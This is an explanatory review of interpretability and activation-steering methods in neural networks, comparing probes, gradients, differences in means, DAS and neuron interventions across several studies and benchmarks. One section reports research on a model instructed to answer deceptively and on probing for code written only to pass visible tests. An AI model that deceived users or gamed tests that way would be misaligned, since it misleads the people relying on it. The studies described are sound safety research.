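Geiger and colleagues also tested DAS on random, untrained networks. The task was to decide whether two pairs of objects had the same relation (both equal or both unequal), and these networks answered at chance. DAS did no better than chance in small networks, but in networks with far more hidden neurons than inputs, it found interchanges that produced the intended answers more often than chance. Geiger and colleagues took this as a sign that DAS cannot create entirely new behaviour from random structure. But the result for large networks suggests that, with enough neurons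 to search, a trained intervention can partly perform a task that the network never learned. Arora and colleagues likewise warn that DAS can make a model produce arbitrary input-output pairs, and they subtract its score on arbitrary labels as a control.

### Why a trained direction can beat the whole activation

DAS sometimes changes the output more than replacing the entire activation does, although the direction is only part of that activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this with the first-order expansion. Let Δ = h_A − h_B. An interchange along v moves the activation by (v·Δ)v, so its effect on the output is approximately

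e(v) = (v·Δ)(g·v)

The effect e(v) = (v·Δ)(g·v) has two factors, where Δ is the difference between the two inputs and g is the output gradient. The first factor is how far the inputs differ along the unit vector v, and the second is how much the output changes per unit of movement along v. The derivative of e(v) with respect to v is (v·Δ)g + (g·v)Δ, so training for a larger effect moves v towards both g and Δ. The effect is largest when v bisects the angle between them.

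The three-neuron network is linear, so these formulas are exact for it. The table shows the effects of steering by 1 and of an interchange that changes x from −1 to +1.

| Direction | Weights on h₁, h₂, h₃ | Effect of steering | Effect of interchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ alone | 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Difference in means | 0.71, 0, 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.00 |
| Output gradient | 0, 0.89, 0.45 | 2.24 | 2.00 |
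| Bisector | 0.44, 0.55, 0.71 | 1.81 | 4.16 |

Replacing the whole activation changes the output by 2, which is the network's own effect. The bisector more than doubles this, partly by moving h₂, which is the same for every input. The gradient and the difference in means both give exactly 2. The inputs differ less along the gradient than along the difference in means, but moving one unit along the gradient changes the output more.

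Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same pattern inside six small language models. They added up the effects over all the places they tested, leaving out one kind of task. Interchanges along the average gradient had 0.93 times the effect of replacing the whole activation, compared with 0.88 times for the difference in means and 2.11 times for the bisector of the two directions.

They also trained DAS with different losses at the last activation before the output, where replacing the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. With the usual loss, which keeps falling as the intended answer becomes more probable, the median effect of DAS was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of replacing the input, depending on the model. When they instead penalised any departure from the input's effect, starting from the same initial directions, the effect of DAS differed from it by a median of 3%. A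 larger effect from DAS than from a probe may therefore be due to the choice of loss rather than a better match to the network's computation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) covers the wider problem of interventions that push activations outside their normal range.

### Trained steering vectors

The same kind of training works for steering. If we want the model to produce a response y* to a prompt, we can choose a vector v that minimises

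L(v) = −Σ log p(y* | h + v)

over many prompts, again with the model's weights fixed. If v starts at zero, the first training step moves it along the average gradient of log p(y*). Later steps recompute the gradient after adding the current v, so training can continue across a curve that a single slope would misjudge.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes reference-free preference steering (RePS), which compares two responses instead of raising the probability of one. Adding the vector should make a response that contains the target concept more probable than a neutral one. A second part of the loss trains the model to suppress the concept when researchers project the vector out.

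According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), RePS and related methods can give strong control but are more complicated to train, have more settings to tune and are harder to interpret. Simple steering losses also lack the factor v·Δ that appears in DAS, so they don't favour directions that normally vary with the model's inputs. This may not matter for steering, where the aim is to change the output, but it does matter when someone takes a successful vector as evidence of how the model normally works.

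### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer?

*Decodability is Not Causality* compared probe weights and gradients in one model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers told the model to answer deceptively, gave it factual statements and recorded whether it called each one true or false. They wanted to know which parts of a truth probe at layer 20 influenced these answers.

To divide the activation into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

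h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ, which is usually 0, is how strongly feature i is active for a given input. The dictionary had 16,384 features. Ablating feature i means subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation.

Their probe ranking ordered features by |w·dᵢ|, the alignment between a feature's direction dᵢ and the probe direction w. Their gradient ranking used the average of |∂M/∂fᵢ|, where M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared in both rankings, as did 12 of the top 100 and 22 of the top 200. This overlap of about 12% was small but far above chance, which would give less than one shared feature in the top 100.

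The researchers then ablated five sets of 16 features. The shared set contained features that ranked high on both measures. They chose the activation-aware set by training a mask to reproduce the probe's reading, a method that accounts for how active each feature is. The table gives averages over five runs of 600 statements each. The model always answered "True" or "False", so the flips were not due to incoherent output.

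| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Ranking by gradient alone did no better than ranking by alignment with the probe. A likely reason is that both rankings leave out the feature's activation, fᵢ. To first order, ablating feature i changes M by −fᵢ ∂M/∂fᵢ, so a feature with a steep gradient has no effect when it is inactive. Taking absolute values also mixes features that favour "True" with features that favour "False", and their effects partly cancel when researchers ablate them together. The first-order estimate suggests ranking by fᵢ ∂M/∂fᵢ, but the researchers did not test that ranking. They chose the most effective set using the probe and the features' activity,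 without gradients.

Projecting out the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, slightly more than any of the 16-feature sets did. The direction was therefore causal, even though the 16 features most aligned with it had a weak effect (6.1%). Those 16 features supplied only part of the probe's reading, and the rest came from features that were less aligned but together contributed more.

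The choice of probe probably helped. The researchers obtained the direction by predicting activations from truth labels, while accounting for whether a statement contained a negation. The direction is therefore a pattern, closer to a difference in means than to the weights of an ordinary classifier. They rejected a logistic probe because its most important features depended heavily on regularisation. With strong regularisation, its top 30 features barely overlapped with those of the unregularised probe, although both were at least 98% accurate on the training data.

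The paper also concludes that the shared features account for much of the whole direction's effect, since ablating them flipped two-thirds as many answers as projecting out the direction. But the ablation changed the probe's reading by only about 5%, whereas projecting out the direction removes the reading entirely. So the shared features probably affect the answer mostly through parts of the activation outside the probe's direction.

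The ablations also did not make the model more honest. In a separate test of 800 statements, ablating the shared set changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Part of the imbalance arose because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but 12% of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4% of the "False" ones. These features seem to control a preference for the word "True" at least as much as a judgement about truth.

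The main results come from one model, one layer, one feature dictionary and one task. When the researchers chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared set still flipped more answers (12.2%) than an equally large set of features that ranked highly only for the probe (8.5%), but the gap was narrower.

A second attempt, using a probe for code written only to pass the visible tests, failed at an earlier stage. In Qwen3-8B, the dictionary's reconstruction preserved 26% of the probe's reading. Most of the probe's signal was in the part of the activations the dictionary left out, so ablating the aligned features barely changed its predictions on the real activations.

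## Why has setting correlated neurons been a poor means of control?

SVCCA, probes and gradients usually give directions that combine many neurons. A simpler method is to find a few neurons that predict a property and set them to the values they take when the property has a different value. Researchers have tried this in translation models, and a close variant in BERT. It sometimes works well, but for most properties it fails more often than it succeeds.

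### Changing the tense of a translation

Bau and colleagues, who erased SVCCA directions from translation models, also tried to control what the models wrote. Their main test used an English–Spanish model:

1. They tagged the words in the source and target sentences with a property, such as past or present tense.
2. They used alignment software to match each English word with the Spanish word that translates it.
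3. For each encoder neuron, they fitted a normal distribution to its activations for each value of the property. They then measured how well these distributions predicted the property of the matching Spanish word.
4. For every word with, say, the past tense, they set the k best-predicting neurons to a new value α and ran the decoder.
5. They tagged and aligned the new translation. It counted as a success if the English word now matched a Spanish word with the intended tense.

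They calculated the new value from the neuron's averages:

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the neuron's average for the current value of the property and μ₂ is its average for the intended value. β has to be negative to move the neuron towards μ₂. Setting β = −1 gives μ₂, and β = −2 overshoots it by the distance between μ₁ and μ₂.

Setting a single neuron changed past tense to present in 67% of cases and present to past in 49%. At the best setting, this lowered BLEU by about 2 points. Setting five neurons changed number (singular or plural) in 37% of cases and gender in 21%, and setting more neurons did not help.

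When the tense change failed, the English verb usually no longer matched any Spanish word in either tense. This happened in 25% of cases for past to present and 42% for present to past, while the old tense survived in only 7–8%. Bau and colleagues count the unmatched cases as a partial success. Some of these translations may have used a noun or an infinitive, and others may have been bad.

Gender may have been hard to control largely because of Spanish grammar rather than the neurons. Most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the model can often change the gender only by choosing another noun. In one example, the translation of "the interested parties" changed from the feminine *las partes* to the masculine *los partidos*, which usually means political parties.

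The low success rates are evidence against controlling a network by picking neurons that each predict the property and fixing their values. The experiment did not test SVCCA directions, so it does not show whether pushing along a direction that two networks share would work.

There is a hint, though, that agreement between networks is a poor guide to control. In one of the English–Spanish models, a neuron that detects plural nouns and one that detects Spanish gender ranked 13th and 14th out of 500 by their best correlation with a neuron in another model. The best tense neuron was not in the top 20, yet tense was the easiest property to control. (The paper does not specify which English–Spanish model it used for the control experiment.)

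### Three rankings of BERT's neurons

Another way to choose neurons is by their weights in a probe that reads the whole layer. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained such probes on translation and language models and ranked neurons by the absolute size of their weights. The probes' loss included one penalty that pushes small weights to zero and another that spreads weight across neurons that carry similar signals. Zeroing the neurons that ranked highest for part of speech or word meaning hurt translation less than zeroing the neurons that recurred across models.

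Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared a version of this ranking with two others, mainly in a multilingual BERT with 768 neurons per layer. They first tested how well a classifier could decode grammatical properties from only the top-ranked neurons. They then changed those neurons' values as the model processed English, Spanish and French sentences, and checked which word it predicted.

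Their main intervention shifted each chosen neuron towards its average for the other value of the property:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + αᵢ(μ′ᵢ − μᵢ)

The factor αᵢ was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and fell towards 0 for the lowest-ranked. A change counted as intended if the model predicted the same dictionary word with a different value of the property, such as "made" instead of "makes". The tests covered eight pairs of language and property, at three layers each. The last column of the table shows the number of tests in which each ranking produced the largest share of intended changes.

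| Ranking | Which neurons come first | Decoding with few neurons | Most intended changes (24 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Those that add most to a classifier already using the neurons ranked above them | Best | 0 |
| Linear | Those with large weights in a linear probe | Usually second | 5 |
| Difference in means | Those whose averages differ most between values | Usually third | 19 |

The rankings that did better at decoding did worse at intervention. With few neurons, even the linear classifier decoded better using the Gaussian ranking than using the linear ranking, so the Gaussian ranking's success at decoding was not just due to the Gaussian classifier.

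However, the difference-in-means ranking had a built-in advantage in the interventions. The intervention shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, so this ranking selects the neurons that shift the most. It also caused more unintended changes than the other rankings, as expected from larger shifts. The linear ranking usually shared more neurons with the difference-in-means ranking than the Gaussian ranking did, which might explain why the linear ranking came second. A fairer test would use the same total shift for every ranking.

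The result also depended on the model. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the difference-in-means ranking was ahead in 11 of 24 tests, the linear ranking was ahead in 8, and 5 were ties. The Gaussian ranking was never ahead there either.

The choice of intervention mattered even more than the choice of neurons. For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons in the difference-in-means ranking changed 49% of BERT's predictions, and 37% of all predictions changed as intended. Zeroing the same 50 neurons changed only 1% of predictions, none of them as intended. An experimenter who had only zeroed the neurons would have concluded that BERT does not use them.

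### When a signal has many copies

A likely reason for the difference is that other neurons carry the same signal. Suppose ten neurons all have the activation x, which is 1 or −1, and the output is their average. A decoder needs only one of them to read x perfectly. But if x = 1 and we set one neuron to −1, the output falls only from 1 to 0.8. Setting five neurons to −1 brings it to 0. To change the output to −1, we would have to set one neuron to −19, or five to −3.

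Zeroing one of the ten neurons lowers the output to 0.9, which might not change the network's answer. A shift much larger than the normal difference, such as eight times as large, can still change the answer. Antverg and Belinkov tried factors from 1 to 12 and found that low factors produced few intended changes.

The example may also explain why the Gaussian ranking was the best for decoding but the worst for intervention. At each step, it adds the neuron that most improves a classifier that already uses the earlier ones. A second copy of a signal improves the classifier very little, so the ranking tends to skip copies. This is efficient for decoding, but to control the output we need to change as many copies as possible.

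There is good evidence that real networks have this kind of redundancy. In most of Antverg and Belinkov's tests, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons at layer 2, or 200–300 at the later layers, before predictions began to change. The task was easy, though, because the model only had to reproduce a word it could see. In one of Dalvi and colleagues' translation models, probes for English part of speech were 93.5% accurate when trained on all neurons, 89.1% when trained on only the top-ranked tenth, and 80.6% when trained on only the bottom-ranked tenth. But much of this accuracy may come from identifying the word, since giving every word its most common part of speech is already 91.6% accurate.

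Information can also be spread across neurons without being copied, so that each neuron carries a different part. Dalvi and colleagues found that a couple of neurons were enough to identify months, whereas nouns, verbs and adjectives each involved several dozen. Bau and colleagues suggest that number and gender were harder to control than tense because more neurons carry them.

That does not seem to be the whole explanation, because setting more neurons did not help. The kind of intervention may be the reason. Setting a neuron to a constant deletes everything else it encoded about the word, so each additional neuron does further damage, whereas shifting its value keeps the differences between words. When Antverg and Belinkov shifted neurons in order of their difference-in-means ranking, the share of intended changes rose until they had shifted between 30 and 120. In BERT models trained on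 a single language, the share reached 61% for grammatical number in Spanish with 30 neurons. However, BERT only had to reproduce a visible word, and no one seems to have tried both interventions on the same translation model.

### Neurons that respond to several things

As more neurons were shifted, the share of intended changes eventually levelled off while other errors kept increasing, so the additional neurons must have affected something other than the target property. For Spanish gender, about a quarter of the changed predictions were already unintended when 50 neurons were shifted.

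Different properties are likely to share some neurons. Dalvi and colleagues found neurons that ranked highly for every form of adjective, and others specific to comparatives or superlatives. A neuron of the first kind could help turn an adjective into another kind of word but would be a poor way to change "larger" to "largest". In XLM-R, the top neurons for different properties overlapped at least as much as expected by chance, and usually more. If many of these neurons are involved in several properties, changing one property will often disturb another.

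A neuron can also predict a property because both depend on something else. Bau and colleagues found a neuron in an English–Arabic model that was positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones. It was also weakly positive for "videos" and "punishments", probably because its activation depends partly on the -s ending that many present-tense verbs share. But it distinguished the irregular past tense "held" too, so its activation didn't depend only on endings, and setting it changed the tense of an Arabic translation.

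In the extreme case, a neuron would respond only to the shared cause and have no effect on the output, like the idle copy h₁ in the three-neuron network. None of these experiments shows how common such neurons are. One could test this by shifting each neuron by the same multiple of its own standard deviation and comparing the effects of neurons that predict the property equally well.

### Setting neurons to values they never take

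Bau and colleagues used LSTMs. In a standard LSTM, the value of an output neuron is always between −1 and 1. Yet to change the tense of one example sentence, they set a neuron to −20 in the French model and −50 in the Chinese one. The French translation came out correctly in the present tense. Chinese verbs have no tense endings, and the Chinese model instead added a word that marks an action in progress, giving "is supporting".

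Even moderate values can ruin the output, though extreme ones don't always. For "the interested parties", setting one neuron correlated with grammatical number in the Spanish model to 0.125 gave the correct singular, *la parte interesada*. Setting it to 0.5 gave *Gran útil*, roughly "great useful", which is singular but meaningless. This output could pass a test that checked only for singular words.

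Because many neurons carry copies of the same signal, an experimenter who changes only a few must set them to extreme values to outweigh the rest, and extreme values are more likely to disrupt later layers. Antverg and Belinkov saw the same tradeoff, with larger shifts producing more intended changes but also widening the gap between intended changes and total errors.

It isn't always obvious which values are normal for a unit. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that setting units in image networks to their average did more harm than setting them to zero, so the average isn't always the milder choice. These networks set all negative activations to zero, so units probably often had a value of zero but rarely had their average value at every position in every image.

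### Are selective neurons important?

Morcos and colleagues also asked whether a neuron that responds strongly to one class of images matters more than one that responds to many. They measured this class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. The score is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

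They then ablated neurons one at a time and measured how much the network's loss rose. In convolutional networks, they ablated a whole feature map, which is the same detector applied across the image. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. The results were similar when they measured how much information a unit carried about all the classes together, instead of its selectivity.

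Total loss may be the wrong measure of a selective neuron's effect. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit hardly affects average accuracy, but found that it often greatly reduces accuracy on a few classes. For example, removing a unit that responded to beds made the network much worse at recognising scenes with beds. Such specific effects matter for controlling a single property, so a selective neuron could still be useful.

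Redundancy complicates both results. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units, so the study penalised selectivity during training instead. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), this experiment showed that networks do not need selective units to perform well, and that learning them sometimes makes performance worse. A network can evidently recognise a class without a neuron for it, in which case an experimenter may have no single neuron to set.

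### The sentiment neuron

The best-known success with a single neuron came from a language model. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM with 4,096 neurons to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then trained a linear classifier on its activations to distinguish positive from negative reviews. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights led the classifier to use surprisingly few neurons (OpenAI, *unsupervised sentiment neuron*). One of these alone was 92.3% accurate on film reviews, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096.

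Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron at 1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews. The reviews were positive at 1, and all of those written at −1 contained negative sentences, but some of the latter also contained positive ones. One published example begins "Great little item." The researchers suggest this happened because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They published samples without counting successes, so we cannot compare the result directly with the 67% for tense.

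Redundancy does not seem to have prevented control here. *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) found that a sentiment classifier did almost as well, and sometimes better, without the sentiment neuron. A classifier using 100 random neurons could also outperform one using only the sentiment neuron. So other neurons also carry plenty of information about sentiment, yet fixing this one was enough to change the text.

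There are two plausible explanations. The other neurons may carry the same information but have little influence on the model's output. Or they may influence the output but change in response to the text. Once the fixed neuron has produced a few positive words, the model takes those words as input, and its other sentiment neurons would then become positive too. This does not happen in the encoder of a translation model, where the remaining neurons still carry the source word's original tense or gender.

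The task was also easier, because many different sentences would have counted as positive. Bau and colleagues required one particular word to take a particular form, in a sentence that still had to be a correct translation.

### Choosing what to steer by its effect

If control is poor partly because neurons are chosen by correlation, choosing components by their causal effect should improve it. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, using attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. A head outputs a vector, so it is a much larger target for intervention than a single neuron.

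Their method starts with two versions of a prompt, such as a request to answer in prose and the same request for verse, together with the model's response to each. It runs the prose prompt but replaces one head's output z with its value z′ from the verse prompt. The head's score is

log p(verse response | z ← z′) − log p(prose response | z ← z′)

which is high if the replacement favours the verse response. The experimenters average this score over 50 pairs of prompts and steer the highest-ranking heads. The method therefore selects heads by how much an interchange affects whole responses, without requiring that one word stand for the behaviour.

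They compared this ranking with four others: attribution patching, which estimates the same effect from gradients; knockouts, which set each head's output to zero; the accuracy of a linear probe on each head; and random choice. The table shows the success rates from steering the chosen heads along their difference in means. Each figure is an average over three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters and 120 combinations of dose and number of heads. Another language model judged the responses and counted one as a success only if it showed the intended behaviour and was fluent and relevant.

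| Heads chosen by | Refusing requests | Less flattery | Answering in verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 42% | 76% | 36% |
| Attribution patching | 40% | 76% | 37% |
| Knockout | 29% | 69% | 26% |
| Probe accuracy | 31% | 67% | 15% |
| Random choice | 22% | 59% | 14% |

For verse, heads chosen by probes were hardly better than random ones, while those chosen by interchange succeeded more than twice as often. Interchange also reduced flattery more than probes did in all three models. For refusal, it did better in two models, but probes were slightly ahead in OLMo (58% to 55%). Attribution patching did about as well as real interchanges with much less computation, so its approximation errors apparently mattered little here.

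Interchange's advantage was less consistent when the researchers replaced each head's output with a scaled average instead of adding the difference in means. The probe ranking then beat interchange in three of the nine combinations of model and task, and tied in one. For verse in Qwen, for example, it succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 20% for interchange. How well a set of heads works evidently depends on the type of intervention.

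Knockouts are also causal tests, but they gave an average success rate of only 26% across all the steering methods, compared with 34% for probes and 40% for interchange. Redundancy may again be part of the reason.

These averages include many badly chosen doses, so they partly measure how sensitive steering with each ranking is to the dose. With a good dose, the choice of heads often made little difference. In Qwen, steering a random 10% of the heads produced refusals in up to 94% of cases, slightly more than the best result for any subset chosen by interchange (90%). Steering every head also produced refusals in 94% of cases at a dose of 1, but in only 6% at a dose of 2. By contrast, steering the top 5% of heads in the interchange ranking produced refusals in at least 80% of cases at every dose from 5 to 9.

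The researchers ranked the heads and measured these success rates on the same 50 prompts per task. They tested only the best of their causal methods on new datasets, where its success rate ranged from 10–30% for flattery to 40–80% for refusal. It is therefore unclear whether, on new prompts, heads chosen by interchange would still outperform heads chosen by probes.

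## Which kind of direction has worked best in direct comparisons?

Two directions at the same place in a network can have very different effects. In studies that compare several kinds of direction, those trained on the model's own output have usually changed that output the most. The difference in means has worked well for steering and takes little compute. Probes have ranked anywhere from second to nearly last, partly, it seems, because researchers trained them in different ways.

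Repeated searches found no study that compares SVCCA, probes and output gradients together. Five studies each cover part of this comparison: an early blog post by Fabien of SaferAI; the CausalGym benchmark from Arora and colleagues; *AxBench*, a larger benchmark from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025); *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* by Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024); and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*.

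| Study | Models | Difference in means | Trained probe | Output gradient | Direction trained on outputs | Relative of CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabien | GPT-2, GPT-J | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Arora and colleagues | Nine Pythia models | yes | yes | no | yes (DAS) | Discriminant analysis |
| Wu and colleagues | Two Gemma 2 models | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bhalla and colleagues | GPT-2, Gemma 2, Llama 2 and 3 | yes | yes | no | In one model | no |
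| *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* | Llama, Qwen, Gemma | yes | no | no | no | Spectral editing |

Discriminant analysis counts as a relative because CCA between activations and a binary label gives the same direction.

### Probes against gradients

Fabien's post is the only one of the five that tests both a trained probe and the raw output gradient. It looks for a direction that represents gender, using pairs of prompts such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". An interchange along a perfect direction would turn the model's output for one prompt into its output for the other.

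In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the probe and the gradient of "she" over "he" both did poorly. In GPT-2 the probe did better, and the gradient nearly matched RLACE, which looks for the direction whose removal best prevents linear classifiers from telling the classes apart. But the gradient generalised less well to new kinds of sentence. Fabien also trained a direction on interchanges, much as DAS does. In GPT-J, this direction and the RLACE direction worked on harder sentences and partly on French ones, although the training data was English.

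Fabien later became less enthusiastic about the trained direction. It did much worse on web text in which a program swapped the names and pronouns, whereas ablation based on the difference in means still worked reasonably well. The training data came from only five handwritten sentence patterns, so the direction may have been fitted partly to them.

### Grammar in the Pythia models

CausalGym covers 29 grammatical tasks and models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each task uses pairs of sentence openings that differ in one respect and have different correct next words. For example, "The author near the senators" should be followed by "is", and "The authors near the senators" by "are". Arora and colleagues used seven methods to find directions, with 400 training examples per task, and ran interchanges along each direction.

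If y_A and y_B are the words that inputs A and B call for, and p* is the model's probability after an interchange from A into B, the score is

log [ p(y_B)/p(y_A) × p*(y_A)/p*(y_B) ]

A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 3.66 means that the interchange multiplied the odds of y_A over y_B by about 39. The benchmark takes the method's highest score across the parts of the sentence in each layer, then averages these scores over layers.

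DAS can teach a model arbitrary answers, so the benchmark includes control tasks that replace the two correct words with "dog" and "give". Selectivity is the task score minus the control score. The table shows the task score and selectivity for the one-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference in means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
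| Difference between two clusters found without labels | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| First principal component | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

(Selectivity can exceed the score because the control score can be negative.)

DAS had the highest score in all nine models, but the probe had higher selectivity in the six largest. Selectivity corrects for a method's ability to learn arbitrary answers. This correction may penalize DAS too much, because a method with that ability may still use the network's real mechanism when there is one.

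Copying the whole activation gives a better reference because it involves no training. In the smallest model, whole-activation copying scored 1.40 on average, compared with 1.16 for the probe, 1.04 for the difference in means and 3.94 for DAS. In the next smallest, the scores were 2.44, 2.22, 1.80 and 5.82, in the same order. The probe came closest to the network's own effect, while DAS scored two to three times as high as that effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-examined the benchmark and attribute DAS's lead over whole-activation copying to its training objective.

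One task shows how misleading the raw score can be. The smallest model had to choose between "ever" and "never" depending on whether the sentence began with "No" or "The". It was right only 38% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Copying the whole activation scored only 0.10, so there was almost no effect in the network to find. The probe also scored 0.10, but DAS scored 5.50.

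### A probe's penalty can change its rank

Discriminant analysis barely beat random directions, although it used the labels. Like unregularised least squares, it gives too much weight to directions along which the activations hardly vary. A shortage of examples cannot fully explain this, since the smallest model had 128 neurons per layer and 400 examples. But sentences built from templates may still leave many directions with almost no variance. SVCCA would discard such directions in its first step, so this result is stronger evidence against plain CCA than against SVCCA.

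The probes did much better because they were trained with a penalty on large weights. Arora and colleagues tuned this penalty in the three smallest models, choosing the value that gave the largest causal effect.

| Model | Probe without penalty | Probe with best penalty | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 0.85 | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| 31 million | 1.77 | 2.26 | 1.80 |
| 70 million | 1.72 | 2.70 | 2.12 |

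(The probe scores come from the tuning data, and those for the difference in means from the test data.)

Without the penalty, the probe would probably have ranked below the difference in means in all three models. Arora and colleagues did not determine the reason, but the result fits what Emneby and colleagues later found, that shrinkage makes regression probes more effective for intervening. For models with more than 70 million parameters, the benchmark reports the better of two probes with different penalties, an advantage that the difference in means did not have.

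A different penalty, which pushes most weights to zero, made the probes worse. In the 70-million-parameter model, it lowered the score from 1.72 to 0.75 at the weakest setting and to 0.17 at the strongest. We would expect this if the signal is spread over many neurons, since the penalty limits the probe to a few of them.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

While CausalGym measures a choice between two words, AxBench tests whether a direction can bring a concept into a whole response, such as references to islands or terms from product development. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features and had GPT-4o-mini write text that expresses each one. They used 144 training examples per concept and tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

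The detection score is the chance that a passage with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. To test steering, the experimenters push along the direction while the model answers ordinary instructions. A second language model gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is 0 if any of them is 0. The experimenters choose the best pushing strength for each concept on half of the instructions and test it on the rest.

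The benchmark also introduced ReFT-r1, a trained direction that uses one vector w both to detect a concept and to steer the model. The method detects the concept from the reading w·h, with negative values set to zero. During training, it adds w to the activations in proportion to the strongest readings, and adjusts w so that the model is more likely to write the example responses.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
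|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only on responses | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The probe, the difference in means and ReFT-r1 detected concepts almost equally well. At steering, the difference in means scored more than twice as high as the probe, and ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the difference in means. The first principal component was far worse than the probe at detecting concepts but slightly better at steering. Choosing an autoencoder feature for its accuracy raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

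The probe may have had no useful effect. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces*, which used 50 AxBench concepts and a different judge, models scored 0.15 to 0.17 without steering. The probe's score of 0.098 is lower than that, though the two sets of scores are only roughly comparable.

Detection was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. The ties at the top therefore don't show that the methods found equally good representations of the concepts.

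Training on outputs did not guarantee good steering, since the vector trained only to make the example responses more likely came last. The benchmark set the steering strength in proportion to each vector's largest detection reading, which may have suited this vector badly because its training did not make those readings meaningful. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting in the smaller model (0.633 against 0.698 at layer 10) but fell well behind in the larger one (0.630 against 1.075 at layer 20).

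AxBench used gradients only for detection, and took them from a classifier trained on the activations. Its gradient results therefore don't show how well it works to push activations along the gradient of the model's output. The gradient multiplied by the activation scored 0.246, far below chance. Reversing its sign would have given 0.754, which suggests that it carried some information but had the wrong sign.

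### Why did probes do better in CausalGym?

CausalGym chose its probe's penalty based on causal effect, whereas the loss AxBench gives for its probe has no penalty. AxBench also labels every token in a passage as positive if the passage expresses the concept, so many of its probe's positive examples are unrelated to the concept. The tasks differ too, and a direction that shifts the odds between "is" and "are" may not be able to make a model write a fluent paragraph about islands. No one has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

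The AxBench ranking agrees with the results of Sadeghi and Becker, who repeated their comparison at ten depths in each of three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best directions for steering were at least as close to the difference in means as the best directions for probing were.

### Making a model mention yoga

Bhalla and colleagues tested simpler concepts in four models. They used ten topics, including yoga, coffee and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". An intervention succeeded if the topic word appeared in the next 30 tokens. Because the methods use different scales, they compared interventions by the size of the change relative to the original activation. Another language model rated the text's coherence, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings.

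The probes were 100% accurate on both training and test sentences for every topic and model, but pushing along their directions worked poorly, as did pushing along differences in means. Both methods needed much larger changes than the logit lens did.

The researchers turned the logit lens into an intervention. The lens uses a matrix U to convert an activation h into word scores, z = Uh. They raised the score of "yoga" in z and used the pseudoinverse of U to convert the result back into an activation. This gives roughly the change in h that comes closest to raising only that score. The lens succeeded about 50% of the time and a trained variant about 60%, both with coherence close to normal. Only ReFT-r1, which the researchers could test in just one model, succeeded more often for the same size of change. Asking for the topic in the prompt gave a better combination of success and coherence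 than any of these methods.

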